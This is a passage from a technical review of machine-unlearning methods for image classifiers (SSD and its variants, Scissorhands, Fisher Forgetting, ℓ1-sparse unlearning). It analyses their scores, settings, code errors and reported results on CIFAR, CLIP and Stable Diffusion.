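The equivalent threshold rises steeply as α approaches the limit. On CIFAR-20, raising α from 10 to 15 triples it. Doubling α to 20 fixed the "baby" edit on CIFAR-100 but would leave a CIFAR-20 network unchanged.

Foster and colleagues searched values of α up to 100, but when the task is to remove a CIFAR-10 class and the scores are correct, every candidate value of 10 or more leaves the network unchanged.

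### An error in the reference code

The limit holds only if the code squares each image's slope before averaging. Lanyon and colleagues found that the original SSD code instead squares the average slope of each batch.

If a batch consists of two images with slopes of +1 and −1, the correct score is 1, but the original code gives 0.

More generally, suppose the slopes have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the code divides the images at random into batches of $B$. The correct score is $m^2 + v$, but the original code gives about $m^2 + v/B$, so it loses most of the contribution from differences between images.

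Images of the same class tend to have similar slopes. For example, one weight in the last layer adds a constant to the score for "rocket". Raising it lowers the loss on every rocket image, so its slope is negative on all of them. Batches from the full training set mix all the classes, so more of the slopes cancel. The error therefore shrinks $F_{\text{all}}$ much more than $F_{\text{forget}}$, which inflates the ratio of $F_{\text{forget}}$ to $F_{\text{all}}$.

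For example, a weight might have a slope of +1 on every rocket image, and of +1 or −1 equally often on all other images. It matters equally to both groups, so its correct ratio is 1. With batches of 64, the original code gives an $F_{\text{forget}}$ of 1 and an $F_{\text{all}}$ of about 1/64, which inflates the ratio to about 64. At α = 10 and λ = 1, SSD would then cut the weight to about a 64th of its value, even though it is just as important for the other classes as for rockets.

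Ratios can also far exceed the limit of $1/s$. If a weight has the same slope on every rocket image and zero slope on all other images, its correct ratio on CIFAR-100 is 100, but batches of 64 give about 3,900. For a CIFAR-10 class, the two ratios are 10 and about 88. On CIFAR-10, α = 10 can therefore work with the original code but do nothing with the corrected code.

The error also makes the result depend on which images share a batch, so two runs on the same network can differ, although Foster and colleagues describe SSD as deterministic.

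Correct scores generally give lower ratios, so α has to be retuned. Lanyon and colleagues kept α = 10 and left the tuning to later work. They report that the correction made SSD more stable and brought it closer to the retrained model, but their variances suggest that 10 is now too high. In whole-class removal, the variance of forget accuracy between trained networks rose from 0.1 to 455, a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Forget accuracy cannot vary that much unless some of the networks still recognise the class.

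Code for elastic weight consolidation often uses the same shortcut. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it, according to van de Ven. In van de Ven's CIFAR-10 tests, the batched and image-by-image scores gave almost the same accuracy (83.4% and 83.3%) once each had its own best setting. This is only partly reassuring for SSD, because SSD divides one set of scores by another and the error distorts the two by different amounts. Elastic weight consolidation uses only one set, so a tunable constant can compensate if the scores are all too small.

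Van de Ven advises against copying the best settings from another paper, especially if its implementation might differ. Yet *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* keeps the published settings while squaring the gradients one record at a time.

Van de Ven also recommends saving time by computing exact scores on fewer images instead of incorrect batched scores on all of them. Exact scores from 500 images per task gave 84.6% accuracy and took no longer than the batched scores. For SSD, a sample for $F_{\text{all}}$ should contain every class in its original proportion, because a weight used by only one class gets its whole score from that class's images.

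### Loss-free SSD

Loss-free SSD replaces the Fisher score with one that needs no labels. For each weight it computes

$$\Omega_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert f(x)\rVert^2}{\partial w_i}\right|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of the network's outputs for image $x$, and $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares. A weight therefore scores highly if a small change to it strongly affects the overall size of the outputs. The selection and dampening rules stay the same. Lanyon and colleagues describe the method as also dividing each importance ratio by the largest ratio in its layer, but the paper that introduced it has no such step.

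Foster and colleagues suggest the new score for owners who want to remove a catalogue of copyrighted images without knowing their labels, or whose model learned partly from guessed labels. Someone removing a class already knows the label of the forget set, so not needing labels helps only when scoring the rest of the training data. The new score may also be less dominated by hard images than the Fisher score, because the size of the outputs doesn't shrink towards zero on images the network fits well.

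Because this score uses the absolute slope rather than its square, its ratios are on a different scale. If a weight's slopes are ten times larger on one set of images than on another, the scores for the two sets differ by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for Fisher scores. Values of α tuned for one score therefore don't suit the other. Foster and colleagues varied α for the rocket class on the ResNet-18, with λ = 1:

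| α | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9% | 0% | 26.6% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 71.9% | 29.4% |

In these results, any α from 5 to 25 works, and 25 is the best value tested. At 50 the network still recognises most rockets, although the attack's score has fallen from 93.4% to 29.4%. That is close to the score at α = 1, where the network is ruined, so the attack's score can't show whether too little or too much was removed.

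The main results use α = 10 on CIFAR-100 and α = 5 for whole classes on CIFAR-20. Loss-free SSD removed "lamp" completely from the Vision Transformer, with 89.0% accuracy on the other classes. After it removed "sea" from the ResNet-18, accuracy on the other classes was 75.4%, compared with 73.6% for SSD.

Loss-free SSD did worse when "sea" was a CIFAR-20 subclass. The ResNet-18's accuracy on the sea images was 18.1% after loss-free SSD, 75.4% after SSD and 91.5% for the retrained model.

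### Adaptive SSD

Adaptive SSD chooses α automatically. Schoepf and colleagues fix λ at 1 and set α to a percentile of the importance ratios:

$$q = 100 - \log(1 + 100\,s), \qquad \alpha = \text{the } q\text{th percentile of } F_{\text{forget}}/F_{\text{all}}.$$

The published formula inverts this ratio, so copying it literally would give the wrong threshold. The paper also doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. With the natural logarithm, removing 1% of the data means changing the 0.69% of weights with the highest ratios, and removing 5% means changing 1.8%. The share of weights changed grows more slowly than the forget set because Schoepf and colleagues assume that similar images rely on some of the same weights.

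A percentile adapts to the ratios each class and network produce, so the method always selects some weights, even for a CIFAR-10 class. It fixed all three failures. After it removed "baby" from the ResNet-18, retain accuracy was 76.1% instead of 44.1%. On the Vision Transformer, forget accuracy fell to 0% for both lamps and electrical devices, and retain accuracy fell by less than half a point. Its worst whole-class result on the ResNet-18 was for natural scenes in CIFAR-20, where retain accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.3%, compared with 82.3% after SSD.

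Subclasses are harder for it. The table gives accuracy on the removed images:

| Removed subclass | Network | Retrained | SSD | Adaptive SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | ResNet-18 | 91.5% | 75.4% | 34.2% |
| Sea | Vision Transformer | 95.1% | 97.1% | 84.8% |
| Baby | ResNet-18 | 80.0% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Baby | Vision Transformer | 93.2% | 94.1% | 40.7% |

Adaptive SSD removes too much in every row. Its formula depends only on the size of the forget set. Rockets as a class, rockets as a subclass and sea as a subclass each make up 1% of the data, so it changes the same number of weights for each. But the retrained column shows that a good edit for sea should change very little.

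Adaptive SSD also applies one α to the whole network. Cho and colleagues instead multiply α and λ by a factor that depends on a layer's depth, so that SSD acts more strongly on the later layers and protects the general features in the early ones. In their tests, this lowered forget accuracy to chance, about as well as SSD did, and retained more accuracy on the other classes in every case. It could be combined with either way of choosing α, but the owner would then also have to choose the shape of the depth curve.

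### Choosing α without a retrained model

When the forget set is a whole class, the owner knows in advance that accuracy on it should be zero, because a network retrained without the class would score zero. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) used this to tune a different editing method, choosing the weakest edit that brought accuracy on the forget set to 1% or less. In five of six configurations, this rule gave the same edit strength as tuning by comparison with a retrained model. In the sixth, the result was almost as good.

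All six configurations removed the same five tree classes from a ResNet-50, so this is narrow evidence, and nobody seems to have tested the rule on SSD. It should carry over fairly well, because lowering α only adds weights to the selection and never changes how far SSD shrinks those already in it. For SSD, the weakest edit is the one with the largest α. A full procedure could look like this:

1. Set aside labelled images of every class that the network did not train on. Use half for tuning and keep the other half for a final check.
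2. Compute $F_{\text{forget}}$ and $F_{\text{all}}$ image by image, then the ratio for each weight. A ratio well above $1/s$ probably means that the code averages before squaring.
3. Set λ to 1.
4. Pick candidate values of α from the ratios themselves, such as those that select 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3% of the weights.
5. Starting with the largest α, apply each edit to a fresh copy of the original network. Measure accuracy on the forget set, and on the tuning images of the removed and remaining classes.
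6. Stop when accuracy on the removed class is 1% or less, then try a few values between this α and the previous one.
7. Accept the largest α that passes, provided that accuracy on the remaining classes has not fallen by more than a limit chosen beforehand. Confirm the result on the images kept for the final check.

The scores don't depend on α, so testing each candidate takes only one multiplication per selected weight and a pass over the test images. A slightly smaller α than the one the rule picks is also worth trying. If retain accuracy hardly changes, the smaller value gives some margin in case the network has only just stopped recognising the class at the rule's α. If no α passes both tests, SSD alone cannot remove the class without an unacceptable loss of accuracy on the retained classes.

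*Potion* (2024), which removes the influence of poisoned training data, also gives some support for starting with weak edits. Its automatic search starts from a conservative setting. It repaired the models slightly better than an extensive search over SSD's settings did, and caused less than half as much damage.

The procedure does not work for subclasses, because the right forget accuracy is unknown without at least one retrained model. In Foster and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, the right accuracy ranged from 10.5% for mushrooms to 91.5% for sea.

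## How to run Scissorhands

Scissorhands removes a class in two stages. Trimming resets the weights that matter most to the forget set to random values. Repairing then fine-tunes the whole network to recover accuracy on the retain set without relearning the forget set. The owner needs both sets of images, and has to choose how many weights to reset, how hard to push against the forget set, and how long and how fast to fine-tune. (A method for compressing the working memory of language models is also called Scissorhands, but has nothing to do with this one.)

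### Scoring the weights

The score estimates how much the loss on the forget set $D_f$ depends on each weight. For a weight $w_j$, Wu and Harandi begin with the loss of the whole network minus its loss without that weight:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\Big[\ell(x,y) - \ell(x,y)\big|_{w_j=0}\Big].$$

Computing this exactly takes one pass through the images with every weight in place, then another pass for each weight, with only that weight removed. A ResNet-18 would need 11 million passes.

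To avoid this, suppose that a dial $m$ multiplies the weight, so that $m=1$ gives the trained network and $m=0$ removes the weight. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the dial at $m=1$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m} = w_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j}.$$

If the slope stayed the same all the way down to $m=0$, removing the weight would change the loss by exactly this amount. Averaging over the forget set gives the approximation

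$$s_j \approx w_j \cdot \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\frac{\partial \ell(x,y)}{\partial w_j}.$$

This product of weight and gradient is the weight's connection sensitivity score. A single pass gives the gradient for every weight, and therefore every score. Wu and Harandi took the score from SNIP, a method for pruning networks before training.

Three made-up weights show what it measures:

| Weight | Average slope on rockets | Score | Estimated loss on rockets without the weight |
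|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.20 | rises by 0.20 |
| 0.40 | +0.50 | +0.20 | falls by 0.20 |
| 0.02 | −2.00 | −0.04 | rises by 0.04 |

The third weight has the steepest slope but a low score, because it is already close to zero and removing it changes little.

Connection sensitivity uses the plain average of the images' slopes, while SSD squares each slope before averaging. The gradient that PyTorch returns for a batch is already the right quantity for connection sensitivity, so the batching error in the original SSD code cannot occur here. The drawback is that slopes of opposite sign cancel.

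The approximation can be far off for a trained network. For example, if a two-class network with a single output score gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and removing one weight lowers that output score by 5, the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.05. It actually rises by about 0.91, because the loss curve is nearly flat at high output scores and much steeper at lower ones. Trimming needs only the order of the weights, though, and on a single image the flatness shrinks every weight's score by the same factor. Across several images, the ones the network fits worst have more influence on the weights' scores, as happens with SSD's score.

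### Which weights to reset, and how many

The paper leaves two points about trimming unclear that an implementer has to settle. One is whether to rank weights by the signed score or its absolute value. Wu and Harandi's formula keeps the sign, and their pseudocode resets the weights with the top values without mentioning absolute values. Taken literally, this would start with the second weight in the table, whose removal makes the network better at recognising rockets. The first weight, which the network relies on to recognise them, would rank last.

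The sensible reading is to rank by absolute value, as SNIP does. The two 0.40 weights then tie, and the third ranks below them. Anyone using Wu and Harandi's published code should check that its ranking step takes the absolute value.

The setting $k$ must be the share of weights that trimming leaves unchanged, because the experiments use values from 0.9 to just under 1.0, and Wu and Harandi report that a larger $k$ resets fewer weights. The paper's text instead describes resetting the top $k$% of the weights. In practice, $k=0.9$ resets 10% of the network, or about 1.1 million weights in a ResNet-18, and $k=0.99$ resets 1%. Wu and Harandi found that results were stable for $k$ of 0.9 or more.

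Scissorhands scores weights using only the forget set, so a weight that matters for every class can score as high as one that matters only for rockets. Weights that detect edges and textures may well rank near the top. SSD avoids changing these weights by comparing the forget set with the full training set, while Scissorhands resets them and relies on the repair stage to restore performance on the other classes.

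Nobody seems to have shown that this ranking works better than choosing weights at random. Wu and Harandi do not compare it with a random selection of the same size, which worked just as well as SalUn's own selection. Lee et al. (2026) also reset weights and then fine-tune, but they choose the weights whose gradients are most similar on the forget and retain sets. They reason that fine-tuning on the retain set then overwrites more of what the network learned from the forget set. Scissorhands also resets shared weights, but only as a side effect.

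Trimming needs only part of the forget set. On CIFAR-100, Wu and Harandi used about 3% of it, which is roughly 150 images if the forget set is a tenth of the training data. A larger share lowered accuracy on the forget, retain and test images. They suggest this happens mainly when the forget and retain images are of the same kind, as in random removal. The effect may be weaker when removing a whole class. For one CIFAR-100 class, 3% would be 15 images, so a full batch is probably a safer start.

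### The repair objective

After trimming, the obvious way to recover accuracy is to fine-tune on the retain set. Wu and Harandi worry that this would also bring back information about the forget set, because similar images teach similar features. They therefore minimise

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \gamma\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, each $L$ is the average loss on that set, and the forgetting weight γ sets how strongly repair pushes the forget-set loss up. (The paper calls it λ.)

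This objective alone does not prevent relearning. If γ is small and the retain and forget sets are similar, a step that lowers the retain loss a lot may also lower the forget loss a little. So Wu and Harandi also require that no step lowers the forget loss.

### Deriving the projected step

Let $g_o$ be the gradient of the whole objective and $g_f$ the gradient of the forget loss. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g$, so it changes the forget loss by about $-\eta\, g\cdot g_f$. The forget loss does not fall if $g\cdot g_f \le 0$. Among all directions that satisfy this, repair takes the one closest to $g_o$:

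$$\min_g \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g-g_o\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g\cdot g_f\le 0.$$

If $g_o\cdot g_f\le 0$ already, the answer is $g_o$ itself. Otherwise the closest allowed direction lies on the boundary, where $g\cdot g_f=0$. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g-g_o\rVert^2 + v\,g\cdot g_f$ to zero gives $g=g_o-v\,g_f$, and the boundary condition then gives $v = g_o\cdot g_f/\lVert g_f\rVert^2$. One formula covers both cases:

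$$g = g_o - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g_o\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\right) g_f .$$

For example, suppose a network has two weights, with gradients $g_o=(3,1)$ and $g_f=(1,1)$. Their dot product is 4, so a descent step along $g_o$ would lower the forget loss. Dividing 4 by the squared length of $g_f$, which is 2, gives $v=2$ and $g=(3,1)-2\,(1,1)=(1,-1)$. The dot product of $g$ and $g_f$ is zero, so a small step along $g$ leaves the forget loss almost unchanged.

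Wu and Harandi instead find $v$ by solving a second optimisation problem, the dual, but their printed version contains an error. It takes the supremum of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g_f\rVert^2v^2 - (g_o\cdot g_f)\,v$ over $v\ge 0$. In the example this is $v^2-4v$, which grows without bound as $v$ increases. Its minimum is at $v=2$, the correct answer. The error occurs in their supplement, where one term changes sign when they substitute $g$ back in. The formula above needs only one division, so an implementation can skip the dual.

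The step has an even simpler form. Write $g_r$ for the gradient of the retain loss, so that $g_o=g_r-\gamma g_f$, and let $c=g_r\cdot g_f/\lVert g_f\rVert^2$. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$g = g_r - \max(\gamma,\,c)\; g_f .$$

Here $c$ measures how much training on the retain set would also lower the forget loss. When $c$ exceeds γ, repair cancels exactly this effect, and γ doesn't change the step. When $c$ is below γ, repair pushes the forget loss up with strength γ. γ therefore sets the minimum strength of the push against the forget set, which explains why a larger γ gives lower forget accuracy.

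The rule holds only for small steps. If repair computes $g_f$ on a batch, forget images outside that batch may still become easier for the network. Momentum also breaks the rule, because it adds earlier directions to the current one. The Adam optimiser breaks it too, because it rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Wu and Harandi used plain stochastic gradient descent for their classifiers but Adam for Stable Diffusion.

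The objective also has no natural stopping point. The loss on an image has no upper limit, and the objective keeps pushing at nearly full strength on a rocket image that the model already confidently misclassifies. Wu and Harandi (2024) point out in *MUNBa*, their later unlearning method, that Scissorhands handles conflicting gradients but not gradients of very different sizes. If $g_f$ is 40 times as long as $g_r$ and γ is 0.05, the forget term is twice the size of the retain term, so repair works mainly on forgetting. MUNBa scales both gradients to the same length before combining them.

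The random-removal results on CIFAR-100 show that repair can miss in either direction:

| Share of training data removed | Forget accuracy, Scissorhands | Forget accuracy, retrained | Retain accuracy (training images), Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.8% | 75.1% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 67.9% | 73.3% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 79.7% | 67.2% | 84.6% |

In the first two rows, Scissorhands made the network worse on the removed images than if it had never trained on them. In the last row, it removed too little, and accuracy on the retain set still fell by about 15 percentage points.

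### What the ablation shows

Wu and Harandi tested parts of the method by removing a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The original network classified all the removed images correctly.

| Projection | Reset weights start from | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Retain accuracy (training images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Uniform random values | 95.4% | 92.9% | 98.9% |
| No | Uniform random values | 98.1% | 93.1% | 99.7% |
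| Yes | Gaussian random values | 94.7% | 92.1% | 97.9% |
| Yes | Zero | 96.1% | 92.9% | 99.1% |
| Yes | One | 84.3% | 83.4% | 87.2% |
| Retrained model | – | 94.8% | 94.3% | 100% |

Without projection, the network relearns much of what it had forgotten about the removed images. With projection, forget accuracy is within a point of the retrained model's, and retain accuracy is 0.8 points lower. This is decent evidence that projection helps with random removal.

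The starting values matter little as long as they are small. Setting the selected weights to zero, which is ordinary pruning, did almost as well as giving them random values. Setting them to one did poorly. Trained weights are typically far smaller than one, so setting thousands of them to one probably does more damage than the repair stage can repair. Wu and Harandi attribute the poor result to difficulty in solving the dual problem, but that seems unlikely because the projection has a solution for any pair of gradients.

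In the same setting, accuracy on the retain and test images peaked at γ = 0.05.

The published ablation does not cover class removal, where projection may matter less. In random removal, the forget images look like the retain images and have the same labels, so learning one set helps with the other and $c$ will often be high. When the forget set is a whole class, such as "rocket", training on any retain image pushes down the score for that class, which by itself raises the forget loss. Features shared between classes have the opposite effect, so the net effect needs to be tested.

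An earlier draft by Wu and Harandi comes closer to one, with a comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The retrained model scored 0% on the forget set, so the removed data must have been whole classes. A simpler version that optimised the two losses together brought forget accuracy down to 0.8% but left only 61.1% accuracy on the retain set. Scissorhands reached 0% on the forget set and 86.8% on the retain set, where the retrained model scored 84.8%. The difference between the two versions is large, but it may not come from projection, because the draft does not specify whether the simpler version also began with trimming, and the draft's repair stage may differ from the published one.

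### The procedure and its settings

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of forget images and multiply it by the weights. Take absolute values.
2. Reset the share $1-k$ of the weights with the highest scores to small random values.
3. Draw one batch from the retain set and one from the forget set, and compute $g_r$ and $g_f$ separately.
4. Compute $c$ and move the weights by $-\eta\,\big(g_r-\max(\gamma,c)\,g_f\big)$.
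5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the chosen number of passes through the retain set, measuring accuracy on held-out images of the removed and remaining classes after each pass.

Wu and Harandi used these settings:

| Setting | SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights kept, $k$ | 0.9 to just under 1.0 | same |
| Forgetting weight, γ | 0.01 to 1.0 | same |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 to 0.005 | same |
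| Passes in the repair stage | 10 | 5 |
| Batch size | 256 | 8 |

Most of these are ranges, and the paper does not list the values used for each result. It also does not give the range of the uniform distribution for the reset weights. The range used to initialise each layer before its original training is a reasonable choice.

The choice within these ranges can make a noticeable difference. After Scissorhands removed 10% of the face identities, test accuracy was 80.2% in the original paper and 85.5% in Wu and Harandi's paper on MUNBa.

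Wu and Harandi suggest choosing $k$ by watching accuracy on the forget and retain sets. When removing a whole class, the target accuracy on the forget set is zero. A cautious approach is to start with $k=0.99$ and γ = 0.05, and to reset more weights or raise γ only if the network still recognises the class.

### Running time

On CIFAR-10, again with a random 10% of the data as the forget set, Scissorhands took 18.2% of the time needed for retraining, while SalUn took 7.5%. Both used about two gigabytes of memory.

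Wu and Harandi attribute the gap to Scissorhands fine-tuning the whole network, while SalUn fine-tunes only the weights it selects. The number of gradients probably contributes more. Retraining took 182 passes through the data and the repair stage took ten, or 5.5% as many, so each repair pass must have taken about three times as long as an ordinary one. That fits the pseudocode, which computes $g_o$ from a retain batch and a forget batch and also computes $g_f$ separately. Computing $g_r$ and $g_f$ once each and combining them as in step 4 should save about a third of the time.

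The saving over retraining also depends on how long the original training took. The face recogniser started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it needed only ten passes of further training, and repairing it took five. If each repair pass also took as long as three ordinary passes, Scissorhands would be slower than retraining. On SVHN, where retraining took 50 passes, Scissorhands would take about 60% as long as retraining.

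Tuning adds to the total time because each candidate setting needs its own repair run. Each run takes 18.2% of the retraining time, so six runs take longer than retraining once.

### Models that know more than the retain set

The repair stage can restore only what the model can relearn from the retain set. This is a serious limitation for a large model trained on data the owner does not have, but it hardly matters for a classifier whose owner has all the original training data.

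Wu and Harandi later showed the problem in tests on CLIP, a network trained on a huge collection of web data to match images with text. They removed from CLIP one of the 37 categories in Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, then checked how well it could still classify ImageNet photographs. The table also includes results for plain fine-tuning on the remaining pet categories and for MUNBa, which has no trimming stage.

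| Method | Removed pet category | Pets test images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 52.2% | 79.1% | 60.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.5% | 91.1% | 56.1% |
| Scissorhands | 0% | 91.4% | 38.0% |
| MUNBa | 2.5% | 95.0% | 59.4% |

Scissorhands reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by more than a third, though its results on pets alone look excellent. Wu and Harandi suspect that trimming erased important knowledge, and the other results support this, since the two methods without trimming did far less damage. When they removed three pet categories at once, ImageNet accuracy fell further, to 33.4%, and the network still recognised 24.7% of the removed pets.

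### Image generators

Wu and Harandi also used Scissorhands to remove classes from Stable Diffusion. They tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes such as "church" and "parachute". After the edit, a classifier found the removed class in none of the images generated from prompts for that class. They checked the other classes with FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones (lower is better). Scissorhands scored 1.09 and SalUn 1.49. The comparison is doubtful, because the MUNBa paper lists SalUn's average as 1.22 and gives 1.49 for a different method, ESD. If 1.22 is correct, Scissorhands' lead shrinks from 0.40 to 0.13, which is small compared with SalUn's range of 0.79 to 2.53 across the ten classes.

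The model's ability to produce nudity was harder to remove. Wu and Harandi used about 400 generated images of nudity as the forget set and about 400 of people wearing clothes as the retain set. After the edit, a detector found no exposed body parts in images made from four plain prompts such as "nudity". But an attack that adds a few chosen words to a prompt brought nudity back for 35.9% of the prompts tested. The same attack succeeded for 11.3% of prompts after SalUn and 3.5% after MUNBa. Scissorhands also worsened FID on ordinary captions from 16.0 to 19.5.

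### Choosing between Scissorhands and SSD

| | SSD | Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed for a removal | Forget set and stored scores | Forget set and retain set |
| Changes to the weights | Shrinks a small share (1.7% for rockets) | Resets up to 10%, then fine-tunes all |
| Repair | None | 5 to 10 passes through the retain set |
| Main settings | α and λ | $k$, γ, learning rate and number of passes |
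| Trying another setting | Apply the rule again and measure accuracy | Run the repair stage again |

An owner who no longer has the retain set can use only SSD. SSD also has a clear advantage when requests keep arriving, because it can reuse the stored scores. For a single request, the time difference may be small. Lanyon and colleagues' corrected SSD code took more than a quarter of the training time, including evaluation, which is at least as large a fraction as Scissorhands needed on CIFAR-10.

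Unlike SSD, Scissorhands has a repair stage that can help it recover from a bad selection of weights. But further training can itself lower accuracy. When Foster and colleagues removed electrical devices from a CIFAR-20 network by plain fine-tuning, accuracy on the other classes fell from 82.6% to 73.2%, compared with 83.2% after SSD.

Better settings can also prevent some of SSD's failures without any repair, including the damage from removing "baby" from CIFAR-100. In *UnAct* (2026), SSD with settings selected on five different classes removed "baby" completely and kept 77.3% accuracy on the other classes, close to the retrained model's 77.8%. *UnAct* also tested choosing SSD's settings without a retrained model, by taking the settings with the highest retain accuracy among those that bring forget accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100, the resulting edited models were as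 close to the retrained model as those chosen by comparing them directly with it.

Neither the SSD paper nor the Scissorhands paper tests the other method, and there seems to be no published comparison of the two on the same class. The nearest is *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), which used SSD and MUNBa to remove "aquarium fish" from a ResNet-18. SSD reduced accuracy on the fish to a very low level, but it also noticeably reduced accuracy on the retained data, especially on closely related classes. MUNBa forgot the fish less completely but better balanced forgetting with accuracy on the retained data. Since MUNBa has no trimming stage, Scissorhands could do better or worse than either. An owner who has the retain set and a small network can find out which of SSD and Scissorhands works better for a particular class by running both and checking accuracy on the classes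 most similar to the one removed.

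## Other ways to prune or edit selected weights

SSD shrinks the weights it selects, and Scissorhands resets them. Other methods add noise to the weights, push them towards zero during further training, train some of them on wrong labels, or subtract what the network learned from particular batches of images. Some methods work without the forget set, and one needs records that the owner can only make during the original training run.

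### Fisher Forgetting: adding noise

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) introduced Fisher Forgetting in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. It adds random noise to every weight, with more noise where the retain set depends less on the weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + c\,F_{\text{retain},i}^{-1/4}\,n_i .$$

Here $n_i$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and $c$ sets the overall strength. The paper's final formula omits $n_i$, although an earlier version of the formula includes it. Without $n_i$, the formula would push every weight upwards by a fixed amount.

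The fourth root comes from a trade-off. Golatkar and colleagues want to stop someone who can inspect the weights from learning anything about the forget set. Let $d_i$ be the gap between an original weight and its retrained value, and let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the noise. The information that remains is then at most about $\sum_i d_i^2/2\sigma_i^2$, so more noise hides more. Noise also raises the loss on the retain set, by about $\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}h_i\sigma_i^2$, where $h_i$ is the curvature. If a factor $\kappa$ sets how much the information counts against the loss, the best noise level satisfies

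$$\sigma_i^4 = \frac{\kappa\, d_i^2}{h_i}.$$

Assuming that the typical gap is the same for all weights, and using the Fisher score for the curvature, gives the rule above.

Fisher Forgetting adds noise in inverse proportion to the fourth root of a weight's score, so a weight whose score is 10,000 times lower than another's gets only ten times as much noise. Fisher Forgetting therefore disturbs the weights that all classes share, while SSD leaves most of them unchanged.

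The argument also depends on the gaps $d_i$ being small. Golatkar and colleagues helped keep them small by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. After they removed one CIFAR-10 class, the network recognised none of that class's training images and 97.4% of those from the other classes. Its test error over all ten classes was 23.7%, against 21.1% for the retrained model. About ten points of each figure come from the removed class.

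Foster and colleagues got a much worse result with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Fisher Forgetting removed the rocket class but left 1.2% accuracy on the other classes, about the same as random guessing. It took 28,744 seconds (almost eight hours), while retraining took 1,805 seconds.

The slowness probably comes from the code. Foster and colleagues' runs took about 3,200 seconds on CIFAR-10, 5,900 on CIFAR-20 and 28,700 on CIFAR-100, roughly in proportion to the number of classes. This suggests the code computes a separate gradient for every possible label of every image. Drawing one label per image at random from the network's predictions, as Kunstner and colleagues suggest, should avoid most of those computations.

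The loss of accuracy may come from too much noise. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) also tested Fisher Forgetting in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* and warn that it needs careful tuning for each network and dataset. When they removed random images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 88.1%. Foster and colleagues used the same architecture and dataset and removed far fewer images, but accuracy on the retained data was 12.7%.

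Even the better result gives little reason to use the method. When Jia and colleagues removed a whole CIFAR-10 class, the network still recognised 20.1% of that class's training images, and the edit took 39 minutes, compared with 43 for retraining. They also point out that the official code deletes the removed class's output from the network. A forget accuracy of zero from that code is therefore not evidence that the noise worked.

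*Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) describes a later method that needs less noise because it first moves the weights towards an estimate of the values they would have after retraining. The method assumes the owner fine-tuned the network from a pretrained one, so it is less suited to a network trained from scratch.

### Making the network sparse

A sparse network is one in which most weights are zero. Jia and colleagues use sparsity in two ways. One is to prune the trained network and then apply an ordinary unlearning method, such as fine-tuning on the retain set, to the weights that are left. The other, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, does both at once by fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the weights:

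$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \mu \sum_i |w_i| .$$

Jia and colleagues write the penalty strength μ as γ. The penalty's slope is μ for every positive weight and −μ for every negative one, so at each training step it moves every weight towards zero by the same small amount, whatever the weight's size. A weight keeps its value only if training on the retain set counteracts this shrinkage. Nothing counteracts it for weights that served only the removed class, because training doesn't use the forget set.

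Jia and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns gradient ascent, which tries to undo the training steps that a particular example caused. It uses the slopes at the final weights, whereas the original steps used the slopes at earlier weights. The mismatch grows with the distance the weights have moved since then and with the curvature of the loss. Their bound on the resulting error is

$$e(m) = \mathcal{O}\!\left(\eta^2\, t\, \lVert m\odot(\theta_t-\theta_0)\rVert\, \sigma(m)\right),$$

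where $m$ marks the weights that survive pruning, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the number of training steps, $\theta_t-\theta_0$ is how far training moved the weights, and $\sigma(m)$ is the largest curvature among the surviving weights. Pruned weights drop out of the distance and cannot contribute to the curvature, so the bound falls as the network gets sparser.

This is only suggestive for class removal, because the bound covers the removal of a single example, and lowering an upper bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error. Pruning the smallest weights may also reduce the distance less than you would expect from the number of weights pruned, since the largest weights have probably moved the most.

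The experiments are stronger evidence. Jia and colleagues tried to remove a CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 by plain fine-tuning, but the network still recognised 77.5% of that class's training images. When they set the smallest 95% of the weights to zero before fine-tuning, this fell to 26.4%, while test accuracy on the other classes stayed at 94.3%. Pruning also helped the other unlearning methods they tried.

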